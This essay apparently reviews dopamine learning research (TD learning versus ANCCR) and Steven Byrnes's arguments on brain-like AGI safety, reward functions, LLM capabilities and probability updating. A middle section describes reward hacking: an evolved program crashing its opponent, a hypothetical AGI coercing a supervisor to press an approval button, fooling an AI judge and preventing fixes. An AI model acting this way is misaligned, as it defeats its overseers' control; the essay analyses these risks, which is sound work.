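Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests in which the two theories made different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where the evidence for reward prediction errors was strongest. In one test, mice new to the experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. The early drops should be the most surprising, so TD learning predicts a response that starts high and declines slightly. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn to like sugar. Drops also caused bigger responses after longer waits, whereas TD learning predicts bigger responses to drops that come sooner than expected.

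Other tests used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. When the team lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon adjusted their licking, but the response to the tone hardly changed, although discounting should have reduced it. When the sugar stopped coming, the response to the tone outlasted the licking. In the table, the error moves gradually back from the reward to the cue, but the team saw no sign of this shift. Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift in another 2022 study, so the team's finding is in dispute.

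Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, trained rats with two sounds. Half the time, one sound was followed by a food pellet and the other by sugar water. They then started giving one of the rewards for free between trials as well. The rats lost more interest in the sound whose reward had become free, and their dopamine response to that sound was weaker too. If free rewards only made waiting more valuable, they should have weakened the response to both sounds equally. ANCCR reproduced most of these results, and a standard TD model did not. Jeong and Namboodiri were among the paper's authors.

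### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught 30 mice that water followed a certain odour three times out of four. Then they doubled the amount of water. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others it came after a new odour. In both groups, the chance that the original odour had come before a given drop of water fell from 1 to 0.5, as in the example with the tones.

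The mice that got water without warning licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. The mice that got a warning licked as much as before, and their dopamine response also fell, but by less. Both groups got the same extra water, so neither a full stomach nor the backward link can explain the difference. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced it.

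Some versions of TD learning failed as well. A version with no predictions between trials predicted no change in either group, and a version in which the mice tracked time perfectly predicted about equal changes in both. In the most successful version, mice are unsure how soon the next trial will start but grow more confident that it is near as time passes. If water sometimes comes unannounced, it may be the next thing to happen, so waiting has a high value. If an odour always comes first, the water is at least a few seconds further off, so waiting has a lower value and the original odour still causes a bigger jump in expected value. The mice behaved as if they tracked time like this. After an odour that signalled no water, those in the unannounced-water group stopped licking and gradually started again over several seconds.

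Qian and colleagues report that this version can also explain Garr's results. In reply, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), from Namboodiri's laboratory, suggest in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice treated the two odours before water as partly the same. If so, water after the new odour still supported the general lesson that an odour comes before water, which protected the learned link between the original odour and water. Water without any odour gave no such protection. With this addition, ANCCR also fits Qian's results.

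### Is TD learning too flexible to be wrong?

Whether TD learning explains Qian's data depends on how the mouse divides up the time between trials, which nobody can observe directly. If one version of TD learning fails, its defenders can always look for another. Jeong and colleagues objected in 2022 that this freedom makes TD learning "currently unfalsifiable".

Their best example is the *dopamine ramp*, a gradual rise as an animal approaches a reward. In basic TD learning a ramp can't last, because an error late in the approach raises the earlier predictions until the error disappears. Theorists have since modified TD learning to produce stable ramps, but the modified version works quite differently from the one that explains Schultz's results in monkeys. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports experiments in which the time between trials determined whether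 ramps appeared. TD models could fit this result if the time between trials changed how steeply they discount the future, but it isn't clear why it should.

Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his team had repeated Namboodiri's tests and could explain most of the data with reward prediction errors. He thinks Namboodiri may have refuted one reward prediction error model but not the whole class. Namboodiri accepts the point but objects that animals can't be using a different algorithm for every paper.

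All TD errors depend on the change in prediction from one moment to the next, so an experiment that targets this feature can test the whole class. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, written in defence of TD learning, describes a 2020 experiment that did this. Mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the researchers suddenly teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens briefly rose when the mice jumped closer and fell when they jumped further away. If dopamine had followed only the change in reward itself, the jumps should have had no effect, since no reward had arrived. The essay argues that ANCCR doesn't reproduce this result, although Namboodiri's laboratory says that it does. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward that was 90% likely fails to arrive than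 when a reward that was 10% likely does.

Researchers can also limit the freedom by having a computer learn how to divide up time. Qian and colleagues trained small artificial neural networks on the odours and rewards that the mice had experienced, using only the TD error to correct them. The networks came to represent the waiting period much as the successful hand-built version did. This is better evidence than a version designed to fit the data, but the same kind of network failed to reproduce Jeong's 2026 results.

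ANCCR is flexible too. It has 12 adjustable settings, and its proponents added the assumption that mice treat the two odours as similar after Qian's results counted against the theory. The addition is reasonable, since psychologists already knew that animals generalise between cues for the same reward, and Qian's mice learned about the second odour unusually quickly. But Namboodiri criticises TD learning for this kind of repair. Neither theory currently explains everything, and no single experiment is a good reason to discard either.

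### Learning faster from fewer rewards

The most striking new result supports ANCCR. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice rewarded about once a minute needed 94 pairings to learn this, while mice rewarded about every ten minutes needed only 8.8. Both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training, so getting ten times as many pairings in that time did not help the first group learn sooner. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern.

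ANCCR predicts this result. It updates its backward link only when a reward arrives, but constantly updates its estimate of how common rewards and cues are. To base both on the same stretch of the past, it has to learn ten times as much from each reward when rewards are ten times rarer. The theory also predicts that mice will need fewer rewards if the sugar follows only half of the tones, since that doubles the time between rewards. Mice trained this way needed about 45 rewards.

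The TD model that Burke and colleagues tested could not match these results with any of the settings they tried. It came closer when they scaled its learning rate by the time between rewards, but nothing in TD learning explains why the brain should do that. With an hour between rewards, the rule predicted that mice would need 1.3 pairings, but they needed 3.6.

The same study found another problem for the basic TD account. In the table, the prediction for the delay grows before the prediction for the light, so the dip at a missing reward should appear in training no later than the burst at the light. In mice that got sugar after half of the tones, the burst at the tone appeared after about 25 missed rewards, and the dip only after about 107. Burke and colleagues concede that a TD model might explain this if it learns that a reward is coming before it learns when. Their study and Jeong's 2026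 one both come from Namboodiri's laboratory, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat them.

### Switching dopamine on and off

These recordings show how dopamine signals change while an animal learns. They can't show that dopamine causes the learning, because the signals might only reflect learning that happens elsewhere in the brain. To test whether dopamine causes learning, researchers have to alter the signals themselves.

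In 2009 Hsing-Chen Tsai and colleagues used light to trigger bursts in the dopamine neurons of mice whenever the mice were in a particular chamber. The mice later preferred that chamber. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues did a more precise experiment, based on an effect called *blocking*. A rat that already knows one cue means sugar normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the rat already expects the sugar. When Steinberg's team stimulated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, as they should if the stimulation acts as an artificial prediction error.

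The experiment's result would also occur if a burst of dopamine made the rat look back for what caused the sugar. The result is harder to explain if dopamine only sets the speed of learning, because a learner with no prediction error has nothing to learn at any speed. That explanation could still work if the rat's prediction was wrong about something other than the amount of reward.

Suppressing dopamine has given less clear results. In one of the 2022 tests, mice got a first cue, then a second cue, then sugar, and Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar. Under TD learning, the mice should have failed to learn. All of them learned, though ANCCR predicted slower learning than normal. Garr and colleagues suppressed dopamine whenever a rat got a free reward, and the rats still lost interest in the matching sound. But when the team suppressed dopamine release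 as rats learned to press a lever for pellets, the rats learned more slowly than they did with another lever that gave the same pellets. Dopamine therefore seems to contribute to some of this learning, and other signals may be able to support part of it.

Garr and colleagues also replaced the food with dopamine stimulation. Rats began to turn in circles when they heard a sound that came before the stimulation, and turned less if they also got stimulation at random times. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the rats' overall movement didn't differ and the team found the effect by comparing 135 measurements of posture and motion, of which three differed. Chance alone would produce one or two at the threshold they used. The team then timed the turning by hand from the videos, which makes the finding more believable.

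The 2026 study by Jeong and colleagues gives dopamine an unexpected role in forgetting. Mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. In one group, the first tone then played repeatedly without sugar. The mice stopped licking, but when the sugar returned they relearned the tone's meaning within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. In a second group, the first tone also stopped bringing sugar, but the second tone still brought it. These mice later relearned the first tone's meaning no faster than they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

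According to the backward-looking theory, each reward that arrived without the first tone weakened the link between that tone and the reward. The team tested this by suppressing dopamine for five seconds after each of those rewards. The mice then kept the memory and relearned quickly. None of the TD-based models the team tried explained all of these results. However, the suppression pushed dopamine below its normal level, so it may have done more than remove a signal.

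Dopamine also affects motivation directly, which complicates experiments like these. Animals that have lost most of their forebrain dopamine stop looking for food and starve, but they still eat food put in their mouths. A change in what an animal does while the light is on may therefore have nothing to do with learning. The most useful experiments, such as Steinberg's and the one on forgetting, test the animal later, when its dopamine neurons are working normally.

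### More than one signal

Both theories treat dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as a single signal, but dopamine signals vary much more across the brain as a whole. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, once advised a colleague to fit the standard reward prediction error to recordings from mice in a virtual maze. It didn't fit, and Daw told The Transmitter that he had been "so blinded" by the simple model. Some dopamine neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement and others to the demands of the task.

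Daw, Ilana Witten and others now propose that each dopamine neuron does signal an error in predicting reward, but bases its prediction on a limited set of inputs. One neuron might use what the mouse sees, and another how it is moving. In their account, the separate errors look disorganized but add up to the overall error in predicting reward.

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice also vary in how much reward they predict. Suppose a cue means either one drop of juice or nine, with equal probability. The average is five, so five drops should produce no error. But some of the neurons would respond to five drops as less than predicted, and others as more. Together they could represent the whole range of likely rewards as well as the average. Theorists call this extension of TD learning *distributional coding*.

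Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum argued in 2025 that dopamine signals errors in predicting what a reward is like, as well as its value. For example, a rat that expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk it likes equally well has predicted the value correctly but still has to learn about the flavour. Such a signal would help to train the animal's world-model. *Kauê M. Costa* (Vergano, 2026), a profile of a neuroscientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes related work that links dopamine with inferring what will happen next.

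Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied *action prediction errors* in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. Suppose a mouse turns left when it hears a high tone, and its habit of doing so has a strength of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is 0.7, and it strengthens the habit whether or not the turn brings a reward. Once the mouse always turns left, the error is close to zero. The signal can therefore make a repeated action automatic, but it doesn't indicate which action is worth repeating. Other dopamine neurons that connect to the same region respond to threats and help mice avoid them.

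Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dopamine sets the learning rate, which determines how much an animal changes its behaviour after a mistake. Dudman compares this to steering a boat, where large corrections help at first but later make you overshoot. The proposal explains why rewards still cause some dopamine release in well-trained animals. Under the reward prediction error hypothesis, a fully predicted reward should cause none.

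Erin Calipari's laboratory at Vanderbilt University found that foot shocks also trigger dopamine release, and that new stimuli trigger the most, which suggests that dopamine signals novelty. Nicolas Tritsch's team found that dopamine levels fluctuate widely even when mice sit still. Tritsch doubts that neurons could detect the effect of a reward against so much background activity.

The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports that specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, in a pathway that links flavours with nutrients. This resembles the kind of arrangement Byrnes expects, in which a particular bodily signal trains a particular set of associations.

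### How much of this does Byrnes need?

Byrnes says that nobody serious still believes the 1990s theory that dopamine is one signal with one clear job. He's right that the variety of dopamine signals rules out the theory's simplest form. But Daw's story shows that only a few years ago, a leading theorist expected the theory to fit complicated data. Qian and colleagues also recorded from six places in the lower part of the striatum and found much the same signal in all of them, so the old theory may still be a good approximation there.

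Byrnes himself gave it up some time ago. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* proposes three kinds of dopamine signal. One carries the overall reward from things like food and pain, another carries a narrower reward suited to one part of the brain, and the third trains circuits to produce a particular reaction, such as a flinch, at the right time. The essay even suggests that no part of the brain does TD learning, because a separate circuit could learn to predict the reward and subtract that prediction from the reward that arrives. In January 2023 he added a warning that the essay has "important errors", but he still thinks the broad picture contains a good deal of truth.

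His present model needs only a weaker claim, that some innate signal, dopamine or not, trains what an animal wants. The rival accounts differ in whether they include such a signal:

| Account | What a burst of dopamine does | Does an innate signal train what the animal wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Classic TD learning | Raises a prediction of reward | Yes |
| Distributional coding | Raises many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic | Yes |
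| Daw and Witten's specialised neurons | Raises predictions that each use part of the available information | Yes |
| ANCCR | Makes the brain look for an event's cause | Yes, because some events are important from birth |
| Learning rate | Makes the animal learn more from its mistakes | Only if something innate decides what counts as a mistake |
| Errors about sensory features | Corrects the world-model | Not through this signal |
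| Action prediction errors | Strengthens what the animal has just done | Not through this signal |
| Novelty | Marks something as new | Only a pull towards new things, at most |

The disagreement between TD learning and ANCCR therefore matters less to Byrnes than to neuroscientists. In both, an animal comes to want what leads to sugar because sugar matters to it from the start. The signals for sensory features and habits don't contradict his claim either, as long as another signal alongside them carries reward. Greenstreet's action prediction errors, for example, need something else to make the mouse choose well in the first place.

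His claim would be in doubt if dopamine turned out to carry only novelty, habits or the speed of learning, and nothing else in the brain served as a reward signal. The stimulation experiments make that unlikely. Tsai's mice came to prefer an ordinary chamber because their dopamine neurons had been stimulated there, and hunger neurons in the hypothalamus strengthen the dopamine response to food. Together these findings suggest how an innate need could produce a learned want, at least for food. They offer much less support for the idea that the wish for approval or a sense of fairness develops the same way, because nearly all the experiments used sugar, water, food or shocks.

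## How much of the safety case would stand without neuroscience?

Byrnes has two arguments for tracing moral motives to a reward function, and neither involves brain experiments. One is about a game-playing program and the other comes from philosophy. If they work, discoveries about dopamine or the hypothalamus can't refute them.

### A reward that is always zero

The game-playing program MuZero looks ahead and picks the moves it predicts will earn the most reward. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (January 2026), Byrnes imagines always setting its reward to zero. He says the program would produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice".

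Suppose a household robot works like MuZero, and its reward is always zero. It can help a neighbour who has fallen over or go on sorting socks. It looks three steps ahead and correctly predicts that helping will end the neighbour's pain. Both options score 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. A better world-model would predict the pain more accurately, but the scores would still be equal.

The example shows that a planner of this kind needs some reward before it can prefer anything, but not that it needs a reward for kindness. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for a full battery, and the neighbour recharges it only when it has been helpful, helping earns that reward. Over time the robot might come to value the neighbour's welfare in itself, much as simple rewards produce friendship according to shard theory.

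Byrnes answers a similar objection in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*. If an AI gets a reward when its supervisor smiles, he expects it to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be nice, because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly. That's plausible, but it is a separate claim about which goals learning favours, and the zero-reward example doesn't support it.

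### From "is" to "ought"

*Hume's law* is the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. It is named after David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Byrnes applies the law to the cortex, arguing that without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could only learn to predict its sensory inputs, and so would learn how things are but never how they should be. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's law.

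Some philosophers have offered counterexamples to the law. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics reply that Searle tacitly assumed that people ought to keep promises. Arthur Prior found a purely logical problem in 1960. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The law therefore needs more careful wording, but Prior's inference wouldn't give anyone a motive.

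A more serious difficulty for Byrnes is that Hume's law concerns statements, but he needs a conclusion about motives. People can agree that they ought to go to the dentist and feel no inclination to go. His argument depends on another of Hume's doctrines, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Philosophers dispute this too. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can motivate a person without any prior desire. Anyone who thinks that reason alone could turn Leila against bacon will probably agree with Nagel.

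Whether a machine's predictions lead to action depends on how somebody has connected its parts. LLMs turn predictions directly into behaviour. In the comments on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes gives an example that works against his own argument. An LLM may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and if developers let it use tools, the same prediction can become an action. The model ends up with something like a human goal after learning only facts about what people write. He also mentions Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no reinforcement learning. It misbehaved badly, but in a recognisably human way.

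A defender of Hume could rightly reply that the rule "do what you predict a person would do" is not itself a fact about the world. But the rule contains nothing about kindness, and an imitator can get kind behaviour from its data without anyone writing a reward function for it.

Both of Byrnes's arguments are therefore much stronger for systems that choose actions by reward and planning than for AI in general. Even for those systems, the zero-reward argument shows only that motives need some reward. To use either argument to explain human kindness, Byrnes also needs neuroscientific evidence that the brain is such a system.

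### The danger without the brain

The FAQ also makes a safety argument with no premise about the brain. The argument applies to any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning, by searching through possible plans, or both.

1. Programmers have to write the reward function in code, and the machine will pursue what the code rewards, whatever they meant by it.
2. A capable planner will find ways to score well that the programmers never considered.
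3. Nobody knows how to write a reward function about the real world that would be safe for such a planner to maximise.

Conclusion: by default, an AGI of this kind will be ruthless.

Researchers have seen small versions of this for years. In one case, a student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to win by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The student could fix the loophole, but Byrnes doubts that such fixes will work on a machine that can foresee and prevent them.

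He has looked at many proposed reward functions and thinks they all fail. If the reward is a supervisor pressing an "approve" button, the machine could kidnap the supervisor's children to force an approval. A reward for "flourishing" is too vague to put into code. If a trained AI model judges the machine's behaviour, the machine will probably learn to fool the judge, much as people already trick chatbots into breaking their rules.

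In the FAQ, Byrnes uses the brain mainly as a reason for optimism. He believes that people also choose their actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most of them aren't ruthless, so some reward function must be able to produce kindness. Someone who rejected his neuroscience could still worry that an AI using these methods would be ruthless, but would lose one of his main reasons for thinking the problem can be solved.

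The evidence for the argument comes mostly from narrow programs that contained no information about people. It is strong evidence that such programs exploit loopholes, but weaker evidence that a general intelligence would be indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes himself calls this way of building AGI terrifying but not certain to be fatal.

### The same division in an engineer's design

Engineers may build such a machine without settling any of the disputes about the brain. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published in 2022 by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, describes a design with a learned world-model and a component that plans actions. A fixed *intrinsic cost* module measures something like discomfort, and a learned critic predicts future discomfort. The machine tries to keep the total low. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the intrinsic cost does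 the job of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem.

LeCun had an engineering reason for this division. If learning could alter the intrinsic cost, the machine's behaviour might drift in bad directions. His paper compares the modules with parts of the brain, so it isn't wholly independent of neuroscience. He matches the fixed module with the amygdala, which Byrnes puts on the learning side, but the design would work the same way even if both men were wrong about the anatomy.

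If developers follow LeCun's plan, they will build a reward function into the AGI themselves. An AGI could therefore have a reward function even if the brain turned out to have nothing like one. The argument about an ill-chosen reward function depends on innate steering in the brain only if the AGI is a copy of the brain.

LeCun thinks developers can write objectives that keep the machine safe and under control. Byrnes published a reply arguing that the design has an unsolved alignment problem. Byrnes says LeCun has never responded and still insists that he has a great plan. As in his disagreement with Hawkins, Byrnes agrees with LeCun about the basic design but disagrees about whether anyone can write safe goals for it, which neuroscience alone can't settle.

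Several companies are working on systems of this general kind. Byrnes lists LeCun's AMI Labs, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Rich Sutton's Oak Lab. He also lists efforts that draw on the brain, including one at his employer, Astera.

### Will AGI be brain-like at all?

All this matters less if LLMs reach general intelligence first. In January 2026 Byrnes argued that they couldn't, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people. He thought imitation made them fairly obedient but unable to "figure things out" far beyond what humans already know. He noted that billions of people invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy with nobody to copy, and doubted that billions of LLMs could do the same in thousands of years.

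Byrnes explains the supposed limit with a thought experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Developers train an LLM on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not build on the ideas in them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student spends weeks on this, and her brain changes as she learns, while the LLM's connections stay fixed and it has only a limited number of processing steps per new word to make sense of the books. It can write notes, but it has to make sense of those within the same limit.

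A critic in the same discussion agreed that current models would fail, but he thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads, so that each one made the next step easier. He added that an AI already knows so much that it might not need to learn a whole new field to automate AI research. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes warns readers not to take the post as an argument that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

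LLMs' achievements since January have seriously challenged his view. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, still judged in August that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Others were more shaken. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes seeing OpenAI announce results on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school.

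In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only rearrange what people have already thought of.

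Byrnes had answered some of the earlier results in his comments on imitative learning. He says mathematicians who study such a proof learn something new in the way you learn a stranger's name, without the years of study a teenager would need to acquire the concepts at the frontier of number theory. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports a similar concession from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

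Byrnes could say the same about the October proof. One new construction is much less than a new field, so the proof doesn't refute his claim if he means that LLMs can't build up a large body of new ideas over a long time. But in January he said that LLMs can't figure things out beyond the human distribution, and on an ordinary reading of those words, the proof seems to do that. He now says that LLMs will never do "a certain kind" of figuring things out, and admits that he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions, which makes the claim harder to test.

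His other example is easier to check. He imagines an AI writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. In January he said that LLMs fell comically short of this. METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

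A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, about 74 times METR's 27-hour figure. Reaching it would take a little over six doublings, or about 22 months if the trend continued. However, the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and models succeed at them only half the time, which isn't enough to run a company. A founder also has to decide which tasks are worth doing and may wait years to find out whether the choice was right. So Byrnes can reasonably say his test remains unmet, but the trend is a poor reason to expect it to stay unmet for long. In December 2026 he still expected a different, brain-like algorithm to meet it first.

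Marblestone's concession in Asterisk, that Byrnes's theory matters little for AI safety if LLMs are enough, covers only the theory of the brain. The argument about rewards could still apply, because developers now train LLMs partly by reinforcement. Byrnes thinks this contributes much less than imitation does. In an example with made-up numbers, imitation raises a network's chance of completing a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement raises it to 90%. If each doubling counts as one bit, the contributions are

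imitation: log₂(10⁹⁷) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement: log₂(900) ≈ 10 bits

A commenter objected that a few bits might matter a great deal if they shaped a model's goals, while most of the others encoded facts like which pastry a bakery is known for, and Byrnes largely agreed. He expects more reinforcement to gradually dilute whatever niceness LLMs have picked up from human writing, though he doesn't know how fast. If he's right, an AGI descended from today's chatbots could become dangerous for much the same reason as a brain-like one, even if his whole account of the brain is wrong.

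## How should confidence change if one of these hypotheses fails?

An argument can have a false premise and a true conclusion. If a hypothesis about the brain fails, confidence in a safety conclusion should fall only to whatever the conclusion would deserve without it. Before anyone knows whether the hypothesis holds, the rule is

chance of the conclusion = (its chance if the hypothesis holds × the chance that it holds) + (its chance if the hypothesis fails × the chance that it fails)

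*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this rule to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if its reasoning is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

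In one of their cases, the argument was flawed but its conclusion still looks right. Physicists had argued that the RHIC particle collider at Brookhaven was safe, partly because more violent collisions happen in space all the time and the Moon and stars are still there. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets usually survive, because only people on a surviving planet can ask the question. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

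Ord and his co-authors worry mostly about tiny probabilities, which a small chance of error can swamp. The same chance of error barely affects a moderate estimate, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. The conclusions about brain-like AGI have moderate probabilities, but the chance that their premises are false is far higher than one in a thousand, so it still matters how likely the conclusions would be if the premises were false. Doubt about the premises also lowers very high estimates. If someone thinks disaster is 99% likely if Byrnes is right about the brain and 30% likely if he isn't, and gives him an 80% chance of being right, they should put the overall chance of disaster at about 85%.

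### A worked example

Suppose innate steering has a 0.7 chance of being true. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Conclusion | Chance if innate steering is true | Chance if it is false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers would give a brain-like AGI goals they didn't intend | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.71 |
| Copying human social instincts would work | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.225 |

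If experiments refuted innate steering, the probability of the first conclusion, the danger, would fall by less than a third, from 0.71 to 0.5, because developers who train an AGI by reward have to write a reward function however the brain works. The probability of the second, the remedy, would fall by more than three-quarters, from 0.225 to 0.05, because developers couldn't copy instincts from circuits that don't exist.

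Evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if innate steering is false as if it is true. The odds on innate steering then fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a probability of about 0.44. The chance of unintended goals falls to about 0.63, and the chance that copying would work to about 0.16.

Turner has published updates of this kind to his claim that genes can't refer directly to learned concepts. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he initially gave a 4% chance in 2022 that several interesting kinds of thought are exceptions. He raised it to 8% after talking to another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, then cut it to 3%, partly because of an argument Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called chicks' pecking innate, and Lehrman replied that it grows out of movements the embryo makes inside the egg.

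Lowering confidence from 8% to 3% is justified only if the new considerations are nearly three times more likely if Turner's view is right than if it is wrong. The pecking example seems too weak to support that. It suggests that chicks practise before they hatch, but it has little to do with whether genes can detect a thought.

### Why the hypotheses don't fail separately

It would be convenient to update on each hypothesis and leave the others alone, but some of them depend on each other. Suppose cortical uniformity has a probability of 0.6. Suppose learning from scratch has a probability of 0.95 if the cortex is uniform and 0.55 if it isn't. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, that gives:

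| | Learning from scratch is true | Learning from scratch is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex is uniform | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Cortex isn't uniform | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

If scientists refuted learning from scratch, the probability that the cortex is uniform would drop from 0.6 to about 0.14, because it is uniform in only 3 of the 21 possibilities that would remain in the second column. If they refuted uniformity instead, the probability of learning from scratch would drop from 0.79 to 0.55.

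The lopsided result comes from the 0.95, which reflects Byrnes's view that he can't make sense of uniformity without learning from scratch. Someone who takes "evolutionary pretraining" seriously might use 0.7 instead, and refuting learning from scratch would then lower the probability of uniformity only to 0.5.

Treating the hypotheses as independent also gives wrong probabilities before any of them fails. Cannell's argument depends on both uniformity and learning from scratch. Multiplying their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.79, gives a 0.47 chance that both hold, but the table gives 0.57.

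Ord and colleagues illustrate the same problem with Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His model was wrong because the physics of the day was incomplete: nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. Similarly, a single discovery about the brain could affect several hypotheses at once. If newborns turned out to have a detailed grasp of other people's feelings in the cortex, that would count against uniformity, learning from scratch and the claim that all motives start in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

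Independent arguments for the same conclusion justify more confidence together than any one of them does alone. If two arguments each have a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%. Byrnes's case for innate steering gains less than this, because his arguments from AI and from mouse experiments both assume that people choose what to do by reward and planning.

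### What each failure does to Byrnes's arguments

| If this fails | Weaker | Stronger | Much the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical uniformity | The 5-to-25-year forecast | Copying social instincts, because there is more time | Indifference; goals that code can't refer to; monitoring motives |
| Learning from scratch | The forecast; copying social instincts; goals that code can't refer to, if they concern people | None clearly | Indifference; goals such as curing Alzheimer's; monitoring motives |
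| Innate steering | Copying social instincts; indifference; the forecast, slightly | None | Goals that code can't refer to; monitoring motives |
| Thought Assessors | Copying social instincts | None clearly | The other four |
| Dopamine as a teaching signal, if something else carries reward | None by much | None | All five |

### If the cortex runs many algorithms

If the uniformity hypothesis were slightly wrong, the 5-to-25-year forecast would hardly change. For example, if Marblestone's guess of 20 or 30 fundamental processes meant 25 algorithms, the 20 teams in the earlier hypothetical example would need four years instead of two. But if there were thousands of unrelated algorithms, that could invalidate the forecast.

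Refuting uniformity makes learning from scratch less likely. Byrnes's arguments rely much more on learning from scratch than on uniformity, so this indirect effect could be larger than the direct one.

The argument about indifference still holds, since an AGI with 25 learning algorithms needs a reward function just as much as an AGI with one. It could even get slightly stronger, because if the cortex used one algorithm for planning and another for understanding people's feelings, a company in a hurry might copy only the first.

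### If the cortex starts with useful content

The strictest form of learning from scratch may already have failed, because mice's inborn attraction to certain smells depends on the cortical amygdala. This makes almost no difference to safety. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* mentions smell as something an AGI can do without. Inborn content in the areas for language, planning or understanding other people would be a serious failure.

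If evolution put more into the cortex than a learning algorithm, brain-like AGI would take longer to build. Developers couldn't just copy the algorithm, add a few drives and start training. They would also have to find out what else evolution had put there, or find a substitute. A substitute may well exist, since an AI can train on far more data than a baby gets, and the extra training might make up for the missing head start. The forecast would therefore be weaker but still plausible.

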